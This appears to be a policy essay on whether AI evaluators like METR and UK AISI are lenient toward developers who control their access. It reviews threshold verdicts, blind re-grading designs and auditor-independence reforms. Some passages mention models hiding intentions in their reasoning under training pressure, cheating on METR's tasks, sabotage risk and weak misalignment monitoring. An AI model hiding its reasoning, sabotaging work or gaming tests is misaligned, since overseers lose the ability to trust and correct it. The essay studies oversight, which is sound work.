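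The cause of the acceleration is just as hard to check. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the proportion. The threshold requires only a plausible link to AI, so the 80% figure could be far too high without changing whether the second condition was met.

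Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions with the company's usual reasons but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check.

### Cotra's personal reading

The day after METR published, Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had not seen the unredacted report and was giving a personal opinion.

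Cotra's reading rests partly on how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to go twice as fast. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers' effective work has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so Cotra settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

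Anthropic's staff had said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match is striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions. METR's earlier trial with programmers also showed that people's sense of how much faster they work is a poor guide to their actual speed.

METR's "plausible" was about the models Anthropic had in mid-July, while Cotra's "already been crossed" was about November. METR's weaker wording therefore does not necessarily mean that it softened an official verdict. Somebody could believe both statements, particularly if progress sped up in between. In the same week as Cotra's statement, Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By then Anthropic and Cotra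 disagreed only about whether the crossing was about to happen or had just happened.

METR, Cotra's employer, depends on Anthropic for access, so publishing the post was at least a small risk. However, an organisation can let an employee say things in a personal capacity that it would hesitate to say officially, so her frankness is weaker evidence about METR's own verdicts.

### How each view explains METR's verdict

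People who think access makes evaluators more lenient in close calls can point to METR's choice of words. METR had a figure of 1.97 and a private admission that the true number might be above two, and it wrote "plausible" in the second half of a sentence that began by agreeing with Anthropic. On this view, an evaluator with no access to lose might have written "probably crossed". METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

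The published numbers don't support "probably", though. The leading indicator was just under two, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Only the redacted evidence could show that METR understated the case, and the people who have seen that evidence are best placed to know whether it did.

Those who trust evaluators' verdicts can reply that METR questioned a public claim that outsiders could hardly check. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have repeated "less than two" with almost no chance of being caught. The verdict also does not look alarmist, since METR said the risk was low. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

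This is good evidence of the evaluator's honesty but only moderate evidence of its courage. Anthropic had privately conceded the same point and was already warning investors about the threshold, and in September its chief executive had publicly named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern. The company therefore had little reason to punish an evaluator for agreeing with it.

METR's exact wording matters less if developers decide close cases themselves. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it, supplied the data and decided what readers could see. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

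This view best explains why the public knows so little about the case, though METR did reveal how close Anthropic thought it was. On balance, the case is weak evidence against the idea that dependence on access biases evaluators' verdicts, and it gives little indication of what METR would do if a developer firmly denied crossing a threshold.

### Agreeing with the conclusion and rejecting the argument

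The pattern in METR's other reviews of Anthropic is harder to interpret. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR graded the reasoning and evidence behind each of Anthropic's claims and found no problem serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

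An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version listed 9 and 3. METR says Anthropic fixed many of the problems. A suspicious reader might think METR bargained its criticism away, but one exchange supports METR's explanation. Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions, and METR asked for details. Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

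The evaluator made the developer's report less favourable to the developer, which made the evaluator's own published review milder. Counting the complaints in the final version would therefore make an evaluator look lenient when it had succeeded in changing the report.

METR's access was limited. It wanted to check Anthropic's answers to its questions by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one such interview when it published. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing. METR thought Opus 4 was still far from being able to carry out serious sabotage. A competent evaluator with no stake would probably have agreed, so the review is weak evidence of how evaluators judge models near a threshold.

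METR's next sabotage review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report during the process, and METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions (METR, 2026). This is much better than a single final review, because readers can see what Anthropic fixed and compare METR's opinions before and after the changes.

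METR (2026) was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

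METR wrote that it would probably disagree with Anthropic if it relied only on the report. It agreed anyway, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that it could. The updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR advised readers to consult the original review.

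A good evaluator should use all the available evidence, and the outside evidence seems sound, since many people were already using Opus 4.6. But an evaluator who wanted to agree would also look for a second reason once the first had failed. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether METR searches just as hard for outside evidence when a developer's report is convincing. If evaluators often find new support for weak safety arguments and seldom challenge strong ones, they are lenient, even if the new support is sound in each case.

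In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do great harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and said examples withheld from the public had lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed all of this, but it asked only for changes that METR considered minor, including an improvement to METR's methodology.

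A publication veto evidently doesn't prevent harsh criticism. But it may still have affected what METR chose to write, and counting redactions can't show whether it did.

METR's admission about its working relationships implied that dependence softened details and tone more than verdicts. The May and October reviews seem to show the reverse, since their details are severe but their verdict is favorable. METR may be protecting its access by giving developers the verdict they want, which is the part they care about most. It is also possible that the risk was low, in which case both reviews reached the right conclusion and were admirably strict about the reasoning. The text of the reviews fits either explanation.

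### When the tests run out

In June, METR (2026) quickly tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. An earlier Mythos model had already reached the upper end of METR's measurement range. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or more.

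METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, make poor choices about which results to focus on. The scores were also consistent with the usual rate of progress, and Anthropic shared a little extra information that supported this conclusion. METR added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

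Those mistakes are evidence of a limit, so "likely unable" is a reasonable verdict. A stricter judge might have said that nobody could tell, because a model that occasionally makes such mistakes may avoid them with better tools or several attempts. A convenient assumption can influence the verdict most here, because when a test has no ceiling, the evaluator has to decide whether a model counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise.

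By September the developer was supplying most of the evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic staff member, and what it knew about earlier models. METR had ten business days to query the model and read its reasoning, and it ran a few tests of its own as a supplement. These included having the model conduct open-ended research and write a report, and having it speed up the training of a small language model. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could edit the summary, as it could for Mythos 5.2.

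An evaluator in that position depends on the developer for facts as well as access. If the developer had chosen flattering evidence, even an unbiased evaluator would reach a lenient verdict. A list of 212 benchmarks leaves less room for selecting favorable results than a list of five, but METR could check only some of the results itself.

### Biology and hacking

SecureBio's review of GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence for or against leniency, because its conclusion is consistent with both High, the rating OpenAI chose in biology, and the more severe Critical. A conclusion that doesn't refer to the threshold avoids a disagreement with the developer, but it may also be the most accurate one a biologist can give.

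UK AISI was much more direct about hacking. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on December 1, 2026, it reported that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness, and the models did original security research to get in. UK AISI concluded that this supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

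The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. An evaluator reluctant to endorse a severe rating could have cited any of these, but UK AISI had little to gain from doing so, because OpenAI had already chosen the most severe rating and UK AISI lost nothing by agreeing. To learn whether an evaluator will dissent, we need cases in which the developer says "not crossed" and the evidence suggests otherwise.

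The same test provides later evidence on OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical in cybersecurity. In UK AISI's attempts, the model never succeeded on the hardest network. This makes the rating look more reasonable, but it doesn't settle how to read OpenAI's threshold.

| Case | Developer's position | Evaluator's verdict | Access and editing terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Risk very low | METR agreed, with three significant objections | Unredacted report and written answers; Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
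| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Risk very low | METR agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Some non-public material |
| Automated research by Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | None given in METR's summary | METR thought it "likely unable" to automate projects of several weeks | Queries to the model and a little extra information |
| Self-improvement by GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | Below the highest threshold | METR agreed | Queries and raw reasoning; OpenAI approved the text |
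| Biology, GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | High, below Critical | SecureBio found substantial help for some people, but weak judgment | Four paragraphs in OpenAI's system card |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Risk low | Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess, but found the report far from adequate | Internal risk report only; Anthropic had a veto and a redaction right and used neither |
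| Acceleration at Anthropic by mid-July, November 2026 | Less than a factor of 2 | METR thought crossing plausible and the risk low | Private report and extensive internal data; redaction right but no veto |
| Hacking by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Critical | UK AISI agreed | Tests with safeguards off |

### Why agreement proves so little

METR's November review is the only one in the table that casts doubt on a developer's claim that its model is below a threshold. Whether one is suspiciously few depends on how often the developers were wrong. If they were right in every other case, perfectly accurate evaluators would have reached the same conclusions.

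Nobody knows what a disinterested judge would have said in these cases, because no such judge has seen the evidence. Several of the cases were also easy. An evaluator that agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4 in 2025 was probably just correct, and including easy cases like that one makes evaluators look more reliable on hard cases than they may be.

The evaluators also addressed different questions. Some verdicts concern the level of risk, others concern a threshold, and SecureBio's concerns neither directly. Counting how many "agreed" and "disagreed" would treat a judgment that catastrophe is unlikely as a judgment that a model had not crossed an early warning line. METR gave opposite-sounding answers to those two questions about the same models.

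### Grading the evidence again

Researchers could learn far more by giving the same evidence to judges with nothing at stake. For each past verdict, they would assemble what the evaluator had seen, including confidential material, and remove the evaluator's and developer's conclusions. Competent people who never need access to the developer's models would then judge the evidence, in a secure room if necessary, for a flat fee paid by someone other than the developer.

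Each judge should give a probability as well as a verdict of "crossed", "not crossed" or "cannot tell". Otherwise a judge who thinks crossing is 45% likely looks the same as one who thinks it is 2% likely. The probabilities also help separate two kinds of disagreement. If the blind judges think crossing is more likely than the evaluator did, the evaluator may have read the evidence too leniently. If the probabilities match but the verdicts don't, the evaluator demanded more proof, which may reflect its ordinary standard or a fear of losing access.

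A separate panel should decide in advance which cases are close, without seeing any verdicts. If the researchers sorted the cases afterwards, they could call a case close because people had disagreed about it, and then find more disagreement in close cases only because of how they had sorted them. The set should also include clear cases for comparison.

The acceleration case would be a good place to start. The judges could read the July policy, the private report and the data behind the figure of 1.97, and then say whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. They would have to ignore everything that happened later, which is difficult because METR's November estimate has been in the news. Hiding the company's name would help only a little, since anyone qualified to judge would probably recognise the company.

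Blind grading can't reveal what the developer kept from the evaluator. If Anthropic had shown METR a flattering selection, the same selection would mislead the new judges, and they would agree with METR. Researchers could test for this by giving half the judges whatever the evaluator requested but didn't receive. A difference between the two halves would suggest that the developer's control of the evidence had affected the evaluator's judgment.

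Anthropic would have to agree to all this, unless somebody could compel it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena the company. Members of Congress would be readers Anthropic hadn't chosen, but they have interests of their own and few are qualified to assess the evidence.

### Comparing verdicts before and after terms change

An evaluator's contract sometimes changes while its staff and methods stay much the same. METR wrote its October misalignment review under a publication veto and its November review without one, and the November verdict was less favourable to Anthropic. We would expect this if the veto had been making METR more lenient.

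But the two reviews also differed in subject and access, and the October review was itself severe, so the comparison can't show whether the veto mattered.

The evidence would be more convincing if several developers changed their terms at different times. Suppose one company gave up its veto in October and another the following April, and an evaluator became stricter with each company only when its veto ended. A general change in the evaluator's mood or in AI would then be an unlikely cause. The two companies' models would still differ, so researchers would also want blind grading. Assigning evaluators to models at random would give even cleaner evidence.

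### How many verdicts it would take

Suppose that disinterested judges would say "not crossed" in 50% of close calls and dependent evaluators in 70%. A study that compares two separate groups of verdicts needs this many in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)²

The 0.6 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The study needs about 93 independent judgments in each group, or 186 in total. The earlier estimate of 40 close calls was lower because it assumed that readers already knew how often a disinterested judge would say "crossed", which in practice they would also have to measure.

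Blind grading needs fewer cases because the evaluator and the blind judge assess the same evidence. If they disagreed in 20% of cases, always with the evaluator more lenient, about 37 cases would be enough. If they disagreed in 30%, with the evaluator more lenient in 25% and stricter in 5%, it would take about 57. Even 37 is several times the number of published reviews in the table, and not all of those were close calls.

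Adding judges to each case helps less than it seems to, because they all read the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. If five judges read each case and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, a study with separate groups would need 279 judgments per group, spread over 56 cases, instead of 93.

A smaller bias would be much harder to detect. If dependence on access raised the share of "not crossed" verdicts from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 388 independent judgments in each group to find the difference. An evaluator could be that lenient throughout its existence and never publish enough verdicts for anyone to detect it.

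## Safeguards that loosen the tie between access and goodwill

Changing what evaluators stand to lose may be easier than detecting leniency afterwards. The strongest evidence that changing these stakes affects judgments is a two-year randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

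### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. On paper, the system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

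The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the readings were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The researchers checked the auditors' reports by sending engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. One was particulate matter in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old system reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings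 as within the limit.

An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because a very clean result might look suspicious. The invented readings therefore clustered on the favourable side of the cutoff, as New York's exam scores did.

### The reform and its effects

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

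- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineers re-checked a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

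The share of particulate readings just under the limit fell from 73% to 39%. Re-checks found only 14% of those factories' readings in that range, so some false reporting continued. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report a factory as compliant when the factory had not hired it, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

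Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through cleaner waste water. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed factories' behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them, and an accurate verdict on an AI model will probably have little effect if nobody acts on it.

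Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the reform mattered most because they had too few factories to test each part separately. Some parts would probably fail alone. Random assignment does little if the fee won't pay for the measurements. Re-checks are weaker if factories can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency wins business. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work.

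Two findings are suggestive, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the researchers began paying for accuracy. Auditors who had recently been re-checked on a reading also became more accurate at factories still under the old system, apparently because they realised engineers might visit those too.

### How far the result carries over

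Gujarat's limit was precise. Everyone agreed that 160 milligrams was too much, but the regulator couldn't trust the readings. The trial therefore shows that dependent judges will misreport facts that nobody checks, and that a reform can largely stop them. It doesn't show that the same reform would work when the standard is vague. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again, but a second evaluator judging whether a model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" can only offer another opinion.

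In the earlier numerical example, the dependent evaluator's bar for saying "crossed" reached 1.0 when d, the chance that a mistake comes to light, was 0.1. Re-checking 20% of its verdicts, as in Gujarat, would raise d to 0.28 and lower the bar to about 0.68 if re-checks always exposed mistakes. If they exposed only half of the mistakes because the threshold was fuzzy, the bar would be about 0.76. Removing the threat to access would lower it to 0.5 however fuzzy the threshold was. For close calls, secure access therefore reduces leniency more than re-checks do, at least if fear of losing access causes it.

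The effect of random assignment also depends on the number of evaluators. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked on the factories, so a factory could not predict which one it would be randomly assigned. If only two or three organisations can judge how much AI is speeding up AI research, choosing among them at random changes little, and a developer will soon meet the same people again.

### Who picks and pays the evaluator

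The AI proposal closest to Gujarat's reform comes from Kalkar and colleagues. They want an oversight body to decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund to collect compulsory fees from AI companies. The fund would select, assign and pay the evaluator for each job, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run it. Anthropic, for example, could not respond to a METR verdict it disliked by giving METR's next assignment to another evaluator.

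The fees have precedents. American drug companies have helped pay for the government's review of their products since 1992, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. But public companies still hire the auditors themselves. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor, and they knew of no reform in force that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

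*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar fund that would also choose the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the industry's Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members. A voluntary scheme like this would be easier to start than a compulsory one, but companies could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms and relies on Meta to add money to its trust.

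Pooled money alone would do little for METR, which takes no fees from developers. It would help evaluators that do charge and might bring in new ones. METR lacks a guarantee that it can return after an unwelcome verdict, so for METR the important part of both plans is that the fund chooses the evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues, who are more cautious, call for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent. Under such terms a developer could still choose its auditor but would find it harder to drop one for being strict.

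Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period. An evaluator that has to leave soon anyway loses less by annoying the company. However, it also leaves just as it begins to understand the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about a client.

### The plan to assign credit raters

In 2010, the United States came close to having a board assign rating agencies to issuers. The Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, that would have let the board choose which agency gave each structured product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, but it could no longer have chosen whichever agency promised a AAA rating.

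Negotiators for the two houses of Congress weakened the plan. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed that summer, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first and allowed it to choose an alternative. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion. That discussion took place the following May, but the SEC never wrote the rule.

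Opponents had argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as officially approved, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality. It was also unclear how a board would measure quality when deciding which agencies should get more work. These objections also apply to AI evaluators, and the last is more serious for them, because bonds eventually default or pay out, while many verdicts on AI models never face such a test. But the plan failed before anyone tried it, so its history is better evidence about the politics of assignment than about whether assignment works.

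### Access that a developer cannot withdraw

A legal right of access would be the most direct way to remove an evaluator's fear of losing access, but its effect depends largely on who holds it. If the right belongs to whichever evaluator the developer hires, the developer can still respond to a harsh report by hiring another, which it can't do if someone else chooses the evaluator.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the evaluator would list the information it needs, the oversight body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if the company objected. They borrow part of the plan from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to data from large online platforms. Researchers must show that they need the data, and the platform can propose an alternative.

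An evaluator that still lacked evidence could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a valid result, so that companies gain nothing by withholding information. The result would deter companies from withholding information only if it had consequences. UK AISI reported that it could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

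In September 2026 more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls on developers to give embedded evaluators the same access as their highly privileged employees, and to protect them from retaliation. It mentions funding that would continue after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Even with both, a company would still choose its evaluators and could decline to invite one back.

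A formal right to access also can't make employees helpful, as conference calls after Regulation Fair Disclosure showed. GovAI recommends that developers grant every request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator that reason. An evaluator could then publish a record of refusals, although slow answers would be harder to document.

Another approach is to give legal protection to evaluators who never had special access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends such protection, called a safe harbour, for outside evaluators who test in good faith. No developer has to choose or invite these evaluators, so they have no privileged access to lose. But they can test only publicly available models, and the verdicts that are hardest to check concern models that companies keep internal.

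### The right to publish

A right to publish stops a developer from suppressing a verdict and makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't make the evaluator's access more secure. It could even increase the pressure on the evaluator, because a harsh public report hurts a developer more than a harsh private one and gives it more reason to look for a different evaluator next time. A right to publish therefore works best alongside some protection for access.

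The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control. Companies would have a limited time to request redactions, and could do so only to protect intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety. GovAI also wants evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. The evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI already have some of these rights.

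Readers may know that a redaction matters without knowing what it hides. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore send the full report to the oversight body, and Brundage and colleagues would send it to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This gives an evaluator at least one informed reader whom the company didn't choose, and who could notice if the verdict was more lenient than the evidence supported. The drawback is that more people hold the company's secrets. Redactions that expired after a few years would also help, since a trick for speeding up AI research is unlikely to stay valuable for long.

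### Second opinions and re-checks

The forum also asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them explain how their conclusions differ. This can reveal leniency only if at least two evaluators answer the same question. But the forum asks for evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas", which a company could satisfy by giving each one a separate subject. OpenAI's first four embedded partners have four different assignments.

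How much a panel of evaluators helps depends on why its members make mistakes. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of wrongly saying "not crossed". If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong less than 3% of the time. If all three are lenient because they fear losing access to the same developer, the figure could be close to 30%. A better panel would include someone with no access to lose, such as a university researcher who never tests unreleased models.

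The evaluators should also submit their verdicts before seeing one another's. Rating agencies became more generous when a rival did, and AI evaluators competing for the same invitations might do the same. The developer must not be able to choose which verdicts readers see, because that would be a form of ratings shopping. These safeguards take a lot of the developer's staff time and duplicate the work of scarce experts.

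Re-checks cost less because they need to cover only a sample. Kalkar and colleagues' fund would reserve money for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The oversight body would also inspect a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator with serious or repeated failings would stop receiving new assignments. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Such inspections could work even if developers still chose their own evaluators, though Gujarat's experience suggests they would work less well.

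The blind re-grading described earlier as a research method could also be used routinely to check close calls. An inspector who reads the evidence without seeing the evaluator's verdict is less likely to defer to it. One disagreement would prove little when the threshold is fuzzy, but if an evaluator's verdicts were repeatedly more lenient than the inspectors', that pattern would call for an explanation.

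Kalkar and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories and mixing simulated cases into evaluators' normal work without telling them which are tests. This would be difficult with a live model, since evaluators know whose model they are testing. It might work for reviews of written evidence, where the organisers could prepare a file with a known answer. However, a planted case reveals fear of a developer only if the evaluator believes a real developer is involved.

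### Fixing the threshold before the test

An evaluator that settles how to interpret a threshold before seeing any results has less room to choose a convenient reading afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing, listing the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. Evaluators could change the plan later if they explained why, and their reports would separate planned tests from exploratory ones.

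METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. A plan could have specified in advance which figure to base the verdict on, though no one can anticipate every oddity in a new model.

A plan for the evaluator is of limited use if the developer can still move the threshold, as Anthropic did with its definition of accelerated research. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of only applying the company's. This would weaken the developer's control over the question the auditor answers, even if the developer still chose the auditor.

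Developers could still game precise criteria, as companies do with precise accounting rules. One solution is to file the plan with an outside body and publish it only after testing. The developer would know what the threshold meant but not which tasks would measure it.

Vague thresholds may also be written into law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found that "imminent catastrophic risk is posed". The draft defines the harm quite precisely, as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. But "imminent" is as open to interpretation as anything in OpenAI's framework, and misjudging it would matter more.

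### What the law requires

Illinois became the third state to regulate the safety of large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits, when its governor signed the act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

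The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Starting in 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

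The act gives auditors a legal right of access for the first time, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The developer also redacts the published report, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The act therefore protects an auditor's access during an audit but not its chance of doing the next one. The old system in Gujarat had the same weakness.

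The Illinois audit covers whether a company has complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own safety framework. The company writes that framework, sets its thresholds, and can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An auditor could find that a company followed its procedure in a borderline case without judging whether it reached the right answer.

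Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue.

California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". A designated organisation must have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, but the company may pay it at market rates. Developers don't have to use one, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

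A developer still has some reason to volunteer for an audit, because a court may consider one done to the state's standards if someone sues over harm from an AI system. But a company that wants an audit for its legal defence and can choose the auditor has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one. The agency can suspend an auditing organisation for conflicts of interest or poor work, which provides some protection.

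According to GovAI, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Koivula and Tlaie note that this applies in specified situations. Because the duty falls on the companies, they find the evaluators themselves.

| Law or proposal | Status | Outside evaluation | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yearly, for large frontier developers | The developer |
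| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | Voluntary | The developer, if it wants one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, as a pilot | Voluntary | The state approves up to five organisations |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign | Required in specified situations | The developer |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Every six months, for very large developers | The Commerce Department would license evaluators |
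| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Every six months | CAISI would license evaluators |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | Academic proposal | Compulsory, depending on risk | The fund |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Academic proposal | Voluntary | The fund |

Both federal proposals rely on licensing. A licence keeps out incompetent evaluators, but a company can still shop among the licensed ones unless somebody else assigns one to it. Official recognition did not stop rating agencies from inflating CDO ratings.

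The Great American AI Act would also protect evaluators from lawsuits, except in cases of willful misconduct. That would help evaluators whom a developer threatened to sue over their criticism, but it would give careless or lenient evaluators less reason to fear mistakes.

### Expertise and secrecy

The people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it. Strict independence rules could leave outside evaluators knowing even less, since the field is small and many qualified people have worked at a developer or have friends there. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and every such rule shrinks the pool of eligible evaluators.

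This is a good reason to write the rules narrowly. Someone who has just left OpenAI could evaluate Google's models without judging former colleagues. Apollo Research adds that only if outside assessment becomes normal can outside evaluators gather expertise across several developers, which no single company can do. Compulsory evaluation would therefore help build this expertise, and the lack of it is the main argument against making evaluation compulsory. The first few years would still be difficult.

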